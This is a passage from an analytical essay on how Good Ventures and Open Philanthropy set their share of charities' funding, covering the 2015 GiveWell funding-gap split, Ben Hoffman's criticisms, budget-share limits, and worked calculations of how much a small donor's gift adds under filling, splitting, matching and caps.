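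Hoffman was not very worried about crowding out other donors. He thought people who choose the same charity as you are probably looking for similar things, so their second choice is likely to be good too. For example, his mother gave to a soup kitchen in San Francisco whose organiser, Charlie, passed on any money he didn't need to other charities. On her advice, he was considering giving to a women's art collective in Haiti that she also supported. Neither of them had studied coordination or worried about displacing other donors.

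Karnofsky had less confidence in where other donors would give instead. He told Hoffman that in 2015 he had thought Good Ventures' last dollar would do slightly less good than a gift to the top charities. If Good Ventures had fully funded those charities, its own dollars would have done slightly more good, but other donors' dollars would have done less, and he guessed that the loss would be larger than the gain.

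The 2015 figures show when that guess would be right. Good Ventures paid half of $88.8 million in funding gaps, so filling them completely would have cost it another $44.4 million. GiveWell expected individuals to give about $15 million. Suppose full funding would have driven all of this money to uses that did no good. The top charities would still have received $29.4 million more than under the split, so full funding would have been better only if a dollar saved by Good Ventures did less than 66% as much good as a dollar given to the top charities (29.4 ÷ 44.4). If the individuals' second choices were half as good as the top charities, the threshold would be 83%.

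The split was defensible if Karnofsky was right that a saved dollar was nearly as valuable, and if the individuals' money would otherwise have done much less good. The case for the split grows stronger as individuals give more. If they had been ready to give the other $44.4 million themselves, full funding from Good Ventures would not have increased the charities' income. The choice would then have depended only on whether Good Ventures or the individuals had a better alternative use for the money.

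So Hoffman's dilemma does not refute the 2015 formula by logic alone, because it compares two uses of Good Ventures' money and leaves out what happens to everyone else's. It does show how much the formula depended on the value of the individuals' second choices. Karnofsky said he had a good sense of what most of the individuals' money would otherwise have done, but gave no figures. GiveWell might also have improved those second choices. Maxwell Fritz, commenting on GiveWell's 2015 announcement, wanted Good Ventures to fill the best funding gaps so that GiveWell could offer the public a new list, even if it was harder to market.

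A reader of Hoffman's series defended the split. If Good Ventures paid for everything GiveWell recommended, other donors would have no reason to follow GiveWell's research, and GiveWell would have to find them again when the foundation's money ran out decades later. The reader also doubted that every displaced donor would look for another good charity, because some had only wanted an excellent option that took no work to find. Hoffman, replying in 2022, took this to mean that GiveWell had an interest in misleading donors. But GiveWell is not misleading the donors in the reader's example, because the charity does lack the money and their gifts do buy more nets.

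The other half of the dilemma applies to the 2016 grant. Karnofsky now guessed that the last dollar was better than a donation to the top charities, so Hoffman asked why Good Ventures was still funding them at all. He accepted that it might need to withdraw gradually, but he thought it should announce this from the start.

In the LessWrong discussion of *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, one commenter objected to the suggestion that GiveWell was being dishonest, arguing that it had hedged because it feared full funding might do harm and felt sure that no funding would. The reply was that hedging makes less sense for a funder that could easily pay the whole amount. That is a good objection if the only aim is to do the most good with each dollar, but Karnofsky had openly said that he had other aims too.

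### Trusting other donors

Hoffman also thought that GiveWell had assumed the worst about its donors. He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. When the game is repeated, a good strategy is usually to cooperate first and retaliate only if the other player doesn't cooperate. Good Ventures could therefore start by paying in full. Hoffman suggested surveying past donors and tracking their behavior to find out whether they really would leave the foundation to pay.

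Karnofsky rejected the comparison. He had wanted the outcome that a friendly discussion with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible. A commenter on Hoffman's summary added that if two donors both like a charity but have different second choices, full cooperation would not mean that one of them pays for it alone. Hoffman replied that Good Ventures could give part of the money up front, see what other people gave, and then fill any remaining gaps.

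But that is filling, which GiveWell had already considered and rejected. Hoffman had a stronger argument when he asked for a test of how donors would behave. Karnofsky replied that full funding might be hard to reverse if it went badly, and that he had had little time to think before the 2015 season. These reasons support caution in the first year, but they are weaker reasons for running no experiments later.

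### How large a fair share?

Hoffman thought that if Good Ventures was going to pay only a share, half was far too little. Its founders intended to give away roughly $10 billion, and 5% of that a year was $500 million. Other donors gave about $40 million to GiveWell's charities in 2015, so Hoffman divided $500 million by $540 million and got a fair share of 93%. He expected the figure to fall somewhat but stay well above 80%. At 80%, Good Ventures would have paid $71 million of the 2015 pool.

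His calculation compares everything that Good Ventures could give to any cause with what other people gave to one short list of charities. A fairer comparison would use those donors' whole charitable budgets. Good Ventures' share would be about 81% if the $40 million was a third of what those donors gave to charity that year, and exactly half if it was 8%. Hoffman recognised the problem and suggested a survey to find the real proportion.

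Hoffman's other check avoids this mistake. Good Ventures was paying about $50 million to the top charities, a tenth of its $500 million. A donor who earned $80,000 and gave away $8,000 would match that by giving the top charities $800. He guessed that GiveWell's donors were already giving substantially more than this, which would mean Good Ventures was doing less than its share. He needed only a rough figure to cast doubt on 50%.

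Karnofsky replied that individual giving would probably grow, and that it would grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. A share based only on what individuals gave at the time would have rewarded them for giving little. He thought 50% was within the range of a fair long-term share. He also repeated that 50% had the advantage of looking arbitrary. A figure above 80% would not have looked arbitrary, because it was so close to the 83% implied by GiveWell's forecast of individual giving.

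This objection counts against the formula. Karnofsky's reasons justify fixing a share in advance, but they would justify a fixed 60% or 70% almost as well. At 70%, the charities would have received nearly $18 million more from Good Ventures in 2015.

### A shortage by choice

Hoffman's sharpest complaint was that the split misled donors. A donor who saw Good Ventures fund part of AMF's work would naturally conclude that the foundation considered AMF one of the best uses of its money but couldn't afford to fund the rest. Hoffman thought it very unlikely that both were true, and he called the result "funding gap theater".

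In the fourth part of his series, Hoffman asked whether the top charities could grow without becoming much less cost-effective. If they couldn't, he argued, Good Ventures could afford to fill their funding gaps indefinitely. Those gaps came to a couple of hundred million dollars in 2015, which was a couple of per cent of the Good Ventures founders' fortune and less than the founders' investments might be expected to earn in a year.

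Hoffman argued that if the charities could grow, money should produce results everyone could see. He counted about 10 million deaths in 2015 from infectious disease, malnutrition and the complications of pregnancy and birth. At $5,000 a life, preventing them all would cost $50 billion, which the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett and Good Ventures could have covered together. Preventing the roughly 850,000 deaths he attributed to neglected tropical diseases would cost about $4.2 billion. He suggested that a foundation could start with a single country, publish its predictions in advance, and use the results to win over other donors.

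These calculations assume that saving the last life costs no more than saving the first, and that a disease eliminated from an area for a year does not return. Hoffman stated the second assumption, and he called the $50 billion an extreme upper bound because costs would almost certainly rise. That leaves many intermediate cases in which the charities can spend several times more, at steadily worse value, without exhausting Good Ventures' money or wiping out a disease. The ranked funding gaps that GiveWell published in 2015 look more like these cases than like either of Hoffman's two.

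Karnofsky denied that anyone had hidden the reason for the shortage, since GiveWell had written openly that Good Ventures was unwilling to pay more than its fair share. He thought most donors came away believing that their money would deliver nets that would otherwise not arrive, and that this was close to the truth. He said most of them did not base their giving on Open Philanthropy's opinion, and many did not know what Open Philanthropy was.

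He was right that AMF's gap was real, because AMF could not buy nets with money that Good Ventures had kept. But donors who did know about Good Ventures might reasonably have wanted the recommendation to mention that one funder could have closed the gap and had chosen not to. This is an objection to how GiveWell presented the gap, since GiveWell could have said so at the top of its appeal and still used the same formula.

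Hoffman proposed that GiveWell and Good Ventures refund anyone who had given to the top charities in this period and felt misled. He accepted that nobody had meant to deceive these donors. He expected few of them to take up the offer, but thought it would still be a strong sign of good faith. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy was very unlikely to take on a time-consuming project mainly to signal that it wanted to cooperate.

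GiveWell had also described the incentives too favourably. It announced in 2015 that the split would avoid any funging, in reality or in appearance. Hoffman, crediting Carl Shulman, pointed out that part of any gap left open one year carries over into the next year's gap and so raises Good Ventures' next grant. A donor who closes some of the gap now therefore reduces what the foundation pays later. The formula was at fault as well as GiveWell's claim about it, and the 2016 budget removed the problem by no longer tying the total grant to the gaps.

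In a later post, *Drowning children are rare*, Hoffman argued more harshly that either large foundations were hoarding money while millions of people died preventable deaths, or charities could not save lives as cheaply as GiveWell claimed. He wrote that GiveWell had worried about Good Ventures saving more than its "fair share" of lives. One reader objected that GiveWell had talked about a fair share of the funding and had never suggested that it would be bad for anyone to save too many lives. Hoffman's two options also leave out Karnofsky's position by the end of 2016, which was that the same money might do even more good later.

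### Attention as well as money

Hoffman thought the worst crowding out was of other people's attention. He knew of several cases in which people in the effective altruism movement were reluctant to investigate a charity because they feared intruding on Open Philanthropy's work. In the fifth part of the series, he described people treating a place on Open Philanthropy's to-do list as proof that someone was handling the matter, when it usually meant that nobody had looked into it yet because the staff had more urgent work.

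He asked Open Philanthropy to publish a list of what it was investigating, what it had abandoned and what it had rejected. Karnofsky saw some merit in this but declined, because people might rely too heavily on grants that never came, and a hastily written entry could cause controversy or confusion. He said anyone who wanted to know could ask.

Asking helps people who already have a project in mind, but it helps less when someone drops an idea early because he assumes Open Philanthropy has it covered. Hoffman's evidence, though, was a handful of conversations, none of them about the 50% formula. Fully funding the top charities could have freed donors to look elsewhere, as he hoped, or convinced even more of them that the professionals were already handling everything.

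Hoffman also doubted that the professionals would do better than the people they displaced. He distinguished the modest claim that Good Ventures could outdo GiveWell's other donors from the bolder claim that Open Philanthropy would have a world-historic impact. He thought the bolder claim was hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's own public statements. If large funders achieve more per dollar, he argued, Open Philanthropy should give its money to even larger institutions, and if small funders do, it should let many individuals decide how to spend it.

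Karnofsky did not think size was the main issue. Open Philanthropy was trying to become expert at giving away large sums, and he expected that expertise to be valuable in the long run. He had only about a year of large grants to base this forecast on.

### Time spent on the wrong question

Karnofsky admitted a mistake in 2016. He had set aside a modest amount of time to improve his thinking about the size of the top charities' grant, and had spent nearly all of it on coordination with other donors. He worried that he was missing something basic, and criticism of the split kept him thinking about it. Looking back, he thought the value of the last dollar mattered more than coordination, both for this grant and for Open Philanthropy's giving as a whole.

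One reader of Hoffman's summary thought coordination had received far too little study, and estimated that a policy that improved the use of Good Ventures' money by 1% would be worth about $100 million. Karnofsky told Hoffman that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with "hacky" answers to such dilemmas when those answers let the organization move on to its next priority.

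## What has Open Philanthropy said about paying most of a grantee's budget?

Some donors believed that Open Philanthropy would never pay more than half of a charity's budget. Karnofsky denied in 2021 that it had such a rule, although his staff had published statements that closely resembled one. The reluctance behind those statements predates the 2015 split and goes back to 2013, when GiveWell had to decide how much of its own budget Good Ventures should pay.

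### GiveWell's limits on its own funding

GiveWell grew from five full-time employees at the start of 2013 to ten by October. Good Ventures was interested enough in some of the research to consider paying much of the cost. GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) gives two reasons why both organisations thought this would be a mistake. First, they wanted to be able to part ways over a serious disagreement, which would be hard for GiveWell if losing the funding forced it to shrink suddenly. Second, GiveWell wanted to serve many donors, and raising much of its money from individuals would keep it accountable to them.

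To limit its reliance on Good Ventures, GiveWell considered what its budget would be if the two had never worked together, and planned to raise about 80% of that amount from other donors. It generally included its generalist staff in that budget. Good Ventures could pay the full cost of work that GiveWell could drop if they stopped working together, such as hiring consultants to advise on a particular cause.

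In October GiveWell (2013) expected core expenses of about $1.2 million over the next year and planned for Good Ventures to pay $240,000 of this, or 20%. Good Ventures would also pay about $100,000 for specialised research, bringing its share of GiveWell's total spending to about 26%.

That left GiveWell about $350,000 short. It did not rule out asking Good Ventures for the money if individuals didn't provide it, but expected that doing so would change its work. It might spend less time on charities with proven programmes, investigate causes that Good Ventures preferred, and write more for foundations than for individuals.

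Readers suggested ways for Good Ventures to pay more without GiveWell losing its independence. Jonathan Kaufelt proposed a kind of "palimony", in which Good Ventures would guarantee GiveWell a fixed income for some years after a split. GiveWell replied that it had discussed this with Good Ventures. A guarantee would make a split less damaging, but it would not help keep GiveWell accountable to individuals, and it would cost Good Ventures much more.

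The philosopher William MacAskill suggested that Good Ventures put $5 million into a separate fund that would match gifts to GiveWell one for one. GiveWell answered that a 50% share from Good Ventures would be too high. A match of one dollar for every four would have kept the share at 20%. But if Good Ventures also promised to give only through the match, it could not give more when individuals gave too little. GiveWell wanted to limit its dependence on Good Ventures and still be able to ask it for more money in an emergency.

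At least one reader refused to donate to GiveWell because they were sure Good Ventures or another big donor would cover any shortfall. An announced limit did not prevent this crowding out, because the reader did not expect Good Ventures to stick to the limit.

Alexander, a GiveWell employee giving his personal view, thought the limit was too strict in this case. He divided the $1.2 million evenly between charity recommendations and GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell expected about $620,000 from individuals and from institutions other than Good Ventures. That was enough to cover the $600,000 for recommendations, so the whole shortfall was in the Labs half. He expected Good Ventures to use Labs' research sooner than individuals would, so he saw little harm in letting it cover the shortfall. If it had, Good Ventures would have paid for nearly all of the Labs half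 and 49% of GiveWell's core budget.

GiveWell made a similar division in August 2015, when it adopted the separate caps of 20% for top charities and 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project. It explained that the project had grown to about half of GiveWell's operating expenses. If costs were split evenly, Good Ventures could pay 35% of the total. GiveWell's board paper, *Explanation of change in our request for funding from Good Ventures*, puts the planned 2015 request at about $1.2 million. The year before, Good Ventures had given $240,000 and a research grant of about $650,000, some of which GiveWell had not yet spent.

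The board paper also proposed that no other individual donor should pay more than 10% of GiveWell's total expenses. One donor had already given more than that, so GiveWell planned to pass on about $250,000 to other organisations. GiveWell was evidently worried about depending on any one person, not only about its unusual relationship with Good Ventures.

Calculating Good Ventures' percentage share required rules about what to count. Good Ventures paid for the office it shared with GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), the value of GiveWell's space counted towards Good Ventures' share. But if Good Ventures wanted a better location or nicer furniture than GiveWell would have chosen, it paid the difference, which did not count.

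### Why some grantees still had funding gaps

Open Philanthropy had to consider the same problem once it was making large grants itself. At the end of 2016, it published its staff's suggestions for individual donors. It explained that there were not more of them because when staff found a funding gap they wanted to fill, they often recommended filling all of it with a single grant, which left nothing to suggest to others. Open Philanthropy was still using the same wording in 2019.

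This is more consistent with a limit on budget share than with Open Philanthropy splitting every funding gap with other donors, since a funder can fill a charity's whole gap and still pay less than half of its budget.

The staff gave reasons for not fully funding eight of the organisations they suggested, and for five of these they wanted the organisation to have other donors. Lewis Bollard, who ran grants for farm animal welfare, suggested Compassion in World Farming USA, which campaigns for better treatment of chickens. Open Philanthropy was already paying about half of the group's budget and did not want to become "the overwhelming funder of any group". It also had to consider the public support test, an American tax rule that requires a public charity to get enough of its money from a broad range of donors.

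Bollard thought Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities as GiveWell recommends health charities, needed many donors for a different reason. Broad support would show the charities it assessed that donors cared about its recommendations. With many donors, Animal Charity Evaluators could also raise salaries without worrying that its income might suddenly disappear. Chloe Cockburn, who worked on criminal justice, thought an individual's dollar probably helped the Alliance for Safety and Justice more than another dollar from Open Philanthropy would.

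Open Philanthropy's firmest statement was about 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Nick Beckstead wrote that Open Philanthropy would not want to provide more than 50% of 80,000 Hours' funding "in any case", citing "coordination/dependence reasons". At the time, 80,000 Hours was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a funder could provide less than half of one organization's budget but more than half of the other's.

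Other gaps had nothing to do with a limit. Cockburn had too many competing uses for her budget. Open Philanthropy had expected other funders to help pay for a panel on biological threats, and they didn't. Staff doubted the value of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Beckstead added that he generally favoured larger grants to effective altruism groups than his colleagues did, and that this disagreement was a large part of why those groups had gaps. A donor who knew only that Open Philanthropy had paid for half of something could not tell why the other half was unfunded.

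### The 2017 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Open Philanthropy was similarly enthusiastic but cautious about the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017) describes a $2.5 million grant, which Beckstead investigated and Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017. CEA could use the money as it liked. It planned to hire staff, raise salaries that Open Philanthropy considered low, spend more on conferences and local groups, and partly fund a small grants programme.

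Open Philanthropy was impressed that people had promised to give about $1.4 billion over their lives through Giving What We Can, CEA's pledge campaign, though it expected them to give only a fraction of that. It was less happy with CEA's research, its sometimes aggressive marketing, and the organisation of its past conferences.

Open Philanthropy planned to renew the grant a year later with $1.25 million to $2.5 million, depending on how CEA's projects went. The size of the renewal was also conditional on Open Philanthropy providing less than 50% of CEA's total budget.

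CEA had spent less than $5 million in its whole history. If Open Philanthropy applied the limit to each year separately, CEA would need a budget of more than $5 million in a single year to receive the full $2.5 million again, and more than $2.5 million to receive even the smallest renewal. The limit could therefore reduce a grant to a charity of CEA's size.

Open Philanthropy also forecast what would happen to the money if it renewed the grant in full, for a total of $5 million:

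| Use of the $5 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| Increase in CEA's 2017 budget | $1.25 million |
| Increase in CEA's 2018 budget | $1.875 million |
| Replacing money CEA would no longer raise from others, and adding to its reserves for 2019 | $1.875 million |

Therefore, 37.5% of the money would add nothing to CEA's spending in those two years. Open Philanthropy did not estimate how much of this $1.875 million would replace other donations and how much would go into reserves. If it were split equally, each grant dollar would displace about 19 cents of other donations. If nearly all of it replaced donations, the figure would approach 37.5 cents. Unlike the displaced donations, money in reserves would still be available for CEA to spend later.

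Funders rarely publish forecasts like this about their own grants, and Open Philanthropy seems to have found the result acceptable. Most of CEA's other supporters were individuals with aims close to Open Philanthropy's, so it was less worried than usual that its money would replace theirs. Presumably they would spend anything they saved on something Open Philanthropy also liked. Hoffman had made much the same argument about donors to his mother's soup kitchen.

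But Open Philanthropy kept the 50% condition. If the limit had existed mainly to stop other donors' money from going elsewhere, Open Philanthropy could have relaxed it for CEA. It gave no reason for the condition on this grant, but a likelier one is concern about CEA depending on it too heavily. Beckstead had mentioned dependence a few months earlier when discussing 80,000 Hours.

### What the staff said about the Good Food Institute

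Some donors had meanwhile begun to take into account what they expected Open Philanthropy to do next. In an online discussion that began in August 2017, someone questioned whether it was worth giving to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to factory-farmed meat and other animal products. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to let the institute run short of money, so other people's donations might achieve very little.

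An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the splitting policy applied only to GiveWell's top charities. Elsewhere, staff weighed the pros and cons of leaving room for other donors in each case, including how those donors were likely to behave. They often avoided paying too high a percentage of a charity's budget, and rough spending targets for a whole cause sometimes limited how much they gave. Otherwise, they generally filled the funding gaps they thought were important.

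Open Philanthropy's share of the Good Food Institute's budget was well below 50%. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Good Food Institute* gives a projected 2016 budget of $2.5 million, of which $500,000, or 20%, was half of a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $1.5 million. Donors could not have predicted whether it was about to give more just from knowing that it disliked paying more than half. The staff member would say only that another grant was possible but not certain, and advised donors to ask the institute what it would do with extra money that year.

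The reply does not fit perfectly with Karnofsky's 2016 update, in which splitting was still the default for the hardest cases of coordination with other donors. Perhaps such cases rarely came up outside GiveWell's list. By the staff member's account, very little of the 2015 formula remained. Staff still considered other donors' incentives, but they had no fixed share to pay.

### Too much money for one person to oversee

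For several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy stopped relying on a single programme officer's recommendation and set up a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers. Its page *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, explains that staff found it hard to know each group well enough to hold it properly accountable, "given how much of their funding we're providing".

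Committee members read and discussed material from the grantees. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. For example, if three members each divided a $9 million budget and chose $1 million, $2 million and $6 million for one charity, it would get $3 million. Using the middle vote instead would give it $2 million, no matter how much more the third member wanted to give. Open Philanthropy wanted to leave room for that kind of individual judgement. Averaging also guarantees that the grants fit the budget, because each member's figures add up to $9 million.

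Under this method, a member who wants the charity to get $4 million can vote for $9 million to raise the average. David Barry had found the same problem when he tried to generalise GiveWell's compromise over the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. Members who know and trust each other may not be tempted to do this, and Open Philanthropy described the members as a small, close-in group.

A committee makes a charity less likely to lose its funding because one programme officer dislikes it, but the money still comes from a single funder. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these groups more deeply than it had, a problem the committee could not solve. Those donors were supposed to be an independent check, but some were apparently relying on Open Philanthropy's investigations instead. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February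 2022 and gave its work to two grantmaking teams.

### "A nervousness thing"

In August 2021, Karnofsky addressed the supposed 50% rule in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A listener had asked whether Open Philanthropy still avoided providing more than half of a charity's money. Rob Wiblin, the host, pointed out that such a limit left a useful role for people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate, because they could supply the other half.

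Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy's reluctance to pay most of a charity's budget had always been just "a nervousness thing". He had seen people claim online that it refused ever to go above 50%, and he thought its position had been distorted as people repeated it. Open Philanthropy already paid more than 50% of the budget of many effective altruism organisations, and sometimes 95%. He did think that having only one funder was unhealthy, because a charity would answer to nobody else and would be afraid of annoying Open Philanthropy. So he became more reluctant as the share approached 100%.

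Still, a careful reader of what the staff wrote about 80,000 Hours and CEA could reasonably have concluded that Open Philanthropy had a rule. Beckstead had ruled out providing more than 50% of the budget "in any case" for 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin worked, and the condition on CEA's renewal was just as definite. Karnofsky's account may describe how Open Philanthropy behaved by 2021 better than it describes what the staff wrote in 2016 and 2017. It is also possible that the 50% limit was always firm for a few charities and loose for the rest.

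He then said that Open Philanthropy sometimes set its share differently. It estimated how much money might be available to a charity from all longtermist donors, who prioritize improving the far future, and paid in proportion to its part of that total. Its share had often been closer to two thirds than to half, and he thought it might fall a lot as other donors came in.

For example, suppose Open Philanthropy has $200 million a year for this kind of work and other donors have $100 million. Its fair share of a charity with a $3 million budget is two thirds, or $2 million. If new donors bring another $100 million, its share falls to half, and it pays $1.5 million.

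This method is closer to Hoffman's calculation of a 93% share than to the fixed 50% that Karnofsky had defended in 2015. It is a better comparison than Hoffman's because it counts all the money that might go to a charity of that kind. But it is harder to check, because someone has to decide which donors might be interested, and outsiders can't know what Open Philanthropy assumed.

Karnofsky thought that a dollar from other donors was worth more than a dollar to the charity, but he did not think it brought in another dollar. He encouraged people to give if they wanted that effect.

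### How much came from the split?

The limit on budget shares cannot have come from the 2015 split, because GiveWell was already limiting Good Ventures' share in 2013. The 50% figure first appeared as a share of the Open Philanthropy Project's costs, three months before GiveWell applied it to its top charities' funding gaps. GiveWell did not explain why it chose that number in August, and the same people may simply have considered half a natural limit in both cases.

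In 2017 Hoffman treated bargaining with other donors and independence as separate concerns. He thought GiveWell should consider the independence of its top charities case by case. For GiveWell itself, he thought the split was a result of the problem and could not solve it, because the same organisation was advising both one huge foundation and the general public. He recommended separating the two kinds of advice completely or admitting that GiveWell's staff were in effect working for Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation that June.

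Most of what Open Philanthropy said about budget shares concerns grantees' independence. The staff wanted charities to have other supporters, and they were uneasy about supervising groups that relied on them so heavily. They have continued to say so. Open Philanthropy (2024) deliberately left funding gaps at organisations that raise money for effective charities, to encourage them to find more donors. The idea of a fair share came from the GiveWell and Good Ventures split, as did the habit of asking what other donors would do if Open Philanthropy paid more.

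The two concerns can lead to very different grants. If ten equally rich foundations like the same charity, each one's fair share is 10%, but one of them could pay 30% without making the charity especially dependent on it. If Open Philanthropy has nearly all the money that could go to a charity, its fair share is nearly 100%, and only the worry about dependence gives it a reason to stop at half. The 95% grants that Karnofsky mentioned are hard to explain as protecting a charity's independence, but they could easily have been a fair share.

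## How much does a small donor's dollar add under each funding rule?

When a funder will pay at most half of a charity's budget, a small donor's dollar can bring in a second dollar from the funder, but only if the funder wants to give more and holds strictly to its limit. Some donors who believed that Open Philanthropy had this limit concluded that every dollar they gave would bring in a second. Under other rules, the same dollar may add only one dollar to the charity's funds, or nothing.

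How much a small donor's dollar adds depends on how the funder changes its grant when someone else gives more. If the funder adds r dollars for each extra outside dollar, the charity's total rises by 1 + r dollars. If the funder cuts its grant, r is negative.

### One charity in one year

The example is again a charity that needs $4 million for next year and has no savings. A funder that fills the gap pays $4 million minus whatever others give. An extra outside dollar saves the funder a dollar, so r is −1 and the charity gains nothing. A funder that covers half of the $4 million pays $2 million whatever others give, so r is 0 and the charity gains the dollar. With one-to-one matching, r is 1 and the charity gains two dollars.

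A strict limit on the funder's share of the money raised takes a little algebra. Call the limit c, the funder's grant F and everyone else's giving D. The funder can pay at most c(F + D). If it wants to give as much as the limit allows, it pays

F = cD / (1 − c),

and the charity's total is

F + D = D / (1 − c).

Each extra outside dollar therefore adds 1/(1 − c) dollars to the total, where c is the limit on the funder's share. That is $2 when the limit is one half. When the limit is two thirds, outside money has to make up at least a third of the total, so each extra outside dollar adds $3.

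Under a limit on the funder's share of the budget, a small donor's dollar brings in more of the funder's money only while the limit stops the funder from giving more. Suppose the limit is 50% and other donors give $1 million. The funder adds $1 million, and the charity has $2 million. If another donor gives $100,000, the funder can add $100,000 too, and the total rises by $200,000.

Now suppose other donors give $2.5 million. The charity needs only $1.5 million more, which is under half of its budget, so the limit no longer reduces the funder's grant. If the other donors give another $100,000, a funder that covers whatever the charity still needs will cut its grant to $1.4 million, and the charity gains nothing. The limit stops having an effect once outside giving reaches $2 million.

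| Rule | An extra $100,000 adds, if others give $1 million | An extra $100,000 adds, if others give $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | nothing | nothing |
| Splitting, at half | $100,000 | $100,000, beyond the $4 million target |
| Matching, one for one | $200,000 | $200,000, beyond the target |
| 50% limit on the planned budget | $100,000 | nothing |
| 50% limit on the money raised | $200,000 | nothing |

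The table assumes that a funder with a limit wants to fill the gap. A limit on the planned budget never doubles a gift, because the funder can pay its $2 million no matter how little others give. A donor who hears only that a funder "won't go above half" can't tell which kind of limit the funder has.

A higher limit multiplies gifts by more but stops doing so sooner. A 95% limit on the money raised would multiply outside gifts by 20, but only until they reached $200,000. Suppose a donor thinks others are equally likely to give any total from nothing to $4 million. Under a 50% limit, a small gift is equally likely to add twice its size or nothing. Under a two-thirds limit, it has a one-in-three chance of adding three times its size and otherwise adds nothing. Under either limit, the gift adds its own amount on average.

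A limit on a funder's share of the money a charity raises works just like a match, as long as the funder would otherwise give more. A 50% limit is equivalent to a one-for-one match, and a two-thirds limit to a two-for-one match. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered a two-for-one match to two of EA Funds' grantmaking funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million each. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp 2023) presented the offer alongside plans to make EA Funds more separate from Open Philanthropy. Under a two-for-one match, each dollar from an outside donor adds $3 to the fund until the matching money runs out, and $1 after that. If other donors would have used up the match anyway, even an early dollar adds only $1.

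A lower limit makes the multiplier smaller. GiveWell caps support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20% of its operating expenses, so each extra $100 from other donors would let it accept another $25 from those two funders, for a total of $125, if they were willing to give more than the cap allowed.

### When the limit is only a preference

Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to provide too much of a charity's budget but had no strict limit, which makes its response to other donations much harder to predict. Suppose a charity with a $4 million budget has raised $1 million from other donors, and someone is considering giving another $100,000. If Open Philanthropy always provides exactly half of the money raised, the charity gains $200,000. If staff have already settled the size of the grant, it gains $100,000. If staff eventually decide that the charity's plans matter more than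 its independence, and pay whatever is missing, it gains nothing.

A donor who puts the chances of these outcomes at 30%, 50% and 20% should expect the gift to add $110,000:

0.3 × $200,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $110,000.

A small donor's gift is expected to add more than its own size only if the funder is more likely to keep to its limit than to fill the gap. Karnofsky guessed that an outside dollar brought in some extra money, but less than another dollar. That fits the view that the funder is somewhat more likely to keep to the limit.

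Melanie Basnak of Coefficient Giving described a similarly wide range. She explained that it often caps its share of the budgets of groups that raise money for effective charities. It would ideally pay about 50%, but it pays between 70% and 100% for many newer grantees. Under a strict 70% limit, each outside dollar would add $3.30 to a group's budget, whereas a funder prepared to pay 100% may fill whatever gap outside donors leave.

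To tell which of these applies, a donor has to find out why the funder stopped giving, because the funder's current share isn't enough to show it. Suppose a funder pays $2.1 million, or 70% of the money raised, and others pay $900,000, leaving the charity $1 million short. If a strict 70% limit caused the shortage, another $100,000 from outside will add about $333,000. If the funder has used up its budget for that cause, the gift will add $100,000.

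A small donor's dollar adds a steadier amount under Open Philanthropy's fair-share calculations. In the earlier example, the funder had $200 million for a type of work and other donors had $100 million, so it paid $2 million of a $3 million budget. If a new donor has $100,000 and gives it all to this charity, the funder's share of the available money falls slightly, and its grant falls by about $670. The gift adds more than 99% of its value, much as it would under a fixed split.

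### When the gap comes back next year

All of this assumes that the charity's needs disappear at the end of the year. When a reader of the 2015 announcement asked what his gift would achieve, GiveWell replied that it would have "a donated dollar's worth of impact this year". That was correct because Good Ventures had already fixed its grants for the year. But it had not fixed the next year's grants, and a gap that stayed open could become part of the next split.

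Carl Shulman's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) works out how much difference this could make. Shulman was then doing some consulting for GiveWell on the Open Philanthropy Project, and called himself an observer at the sidelines.

He began with an extreme case in which a charity has a $1 billion gap on 1 December and a large donor pays half of whatever is still missing every day that month. If nobody else gives, the large donor has paid all but 47 cents by the end of the month. If a small donor gives $1,000 with ten days left, the gap shrinks by $1,000 that day, but the large donor then pays $500 less the next day, $250 less the day after, and so on, so the charity ends the month less than a dollar better off. Although each payment follows the splitting rule, the result is almost the same as if the large donor had filled the whole gap.

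Annual splitting also offsets a small donor's gift, but more slowly. Suppose a $100,000 gift closes part of a gap that would otherwise have stayed open. The next year's gap is $100,000 smaller, so a funder that covers half of it gives $50,000 less. The gift's remaining effect is therefore $50,000 after one new split, $25,000 after two and $12,500 after three.

GiveWell's notes of its discussion with S. Nageeb Ali describe a mixture of splitting and filling. Under that mixture, an outside dollar would have saved Good Ventures 50 cents in the second round of the same season, so it would have added only 50 cents to the charity's funds.

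How much a gift adds in practice depends on how long the charity's needs last. If an opportunity disappears within a few months, the funder cannot pay for it later, and a split works as GiveWell described. If needs last until the next giving season and the charity meets the oldest first, the result is very different.

Shulman imagined $100 million of new needs each year and a funder that pays half of the total gap. The funder pays $50 million in the first year. In the second, the unmet $50 million brings the gap to $150 million, so the funder pays $75 million, enough to clear the old needs before they expire. Its annual payment gradually approaches $100 million. The funder is then paying for everything a year late, though it still describes its share as half, and a gift from anyone else mostly reduces what the funder pays.

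He thought it more realistic that some fraction, x, of the open needs would disappear each year. A village might miss a distribution of bed nets, or a government might lose interest in a programme. We can find what a gift adds by following the need it would have met and seeing how much would have gone unmet without it.

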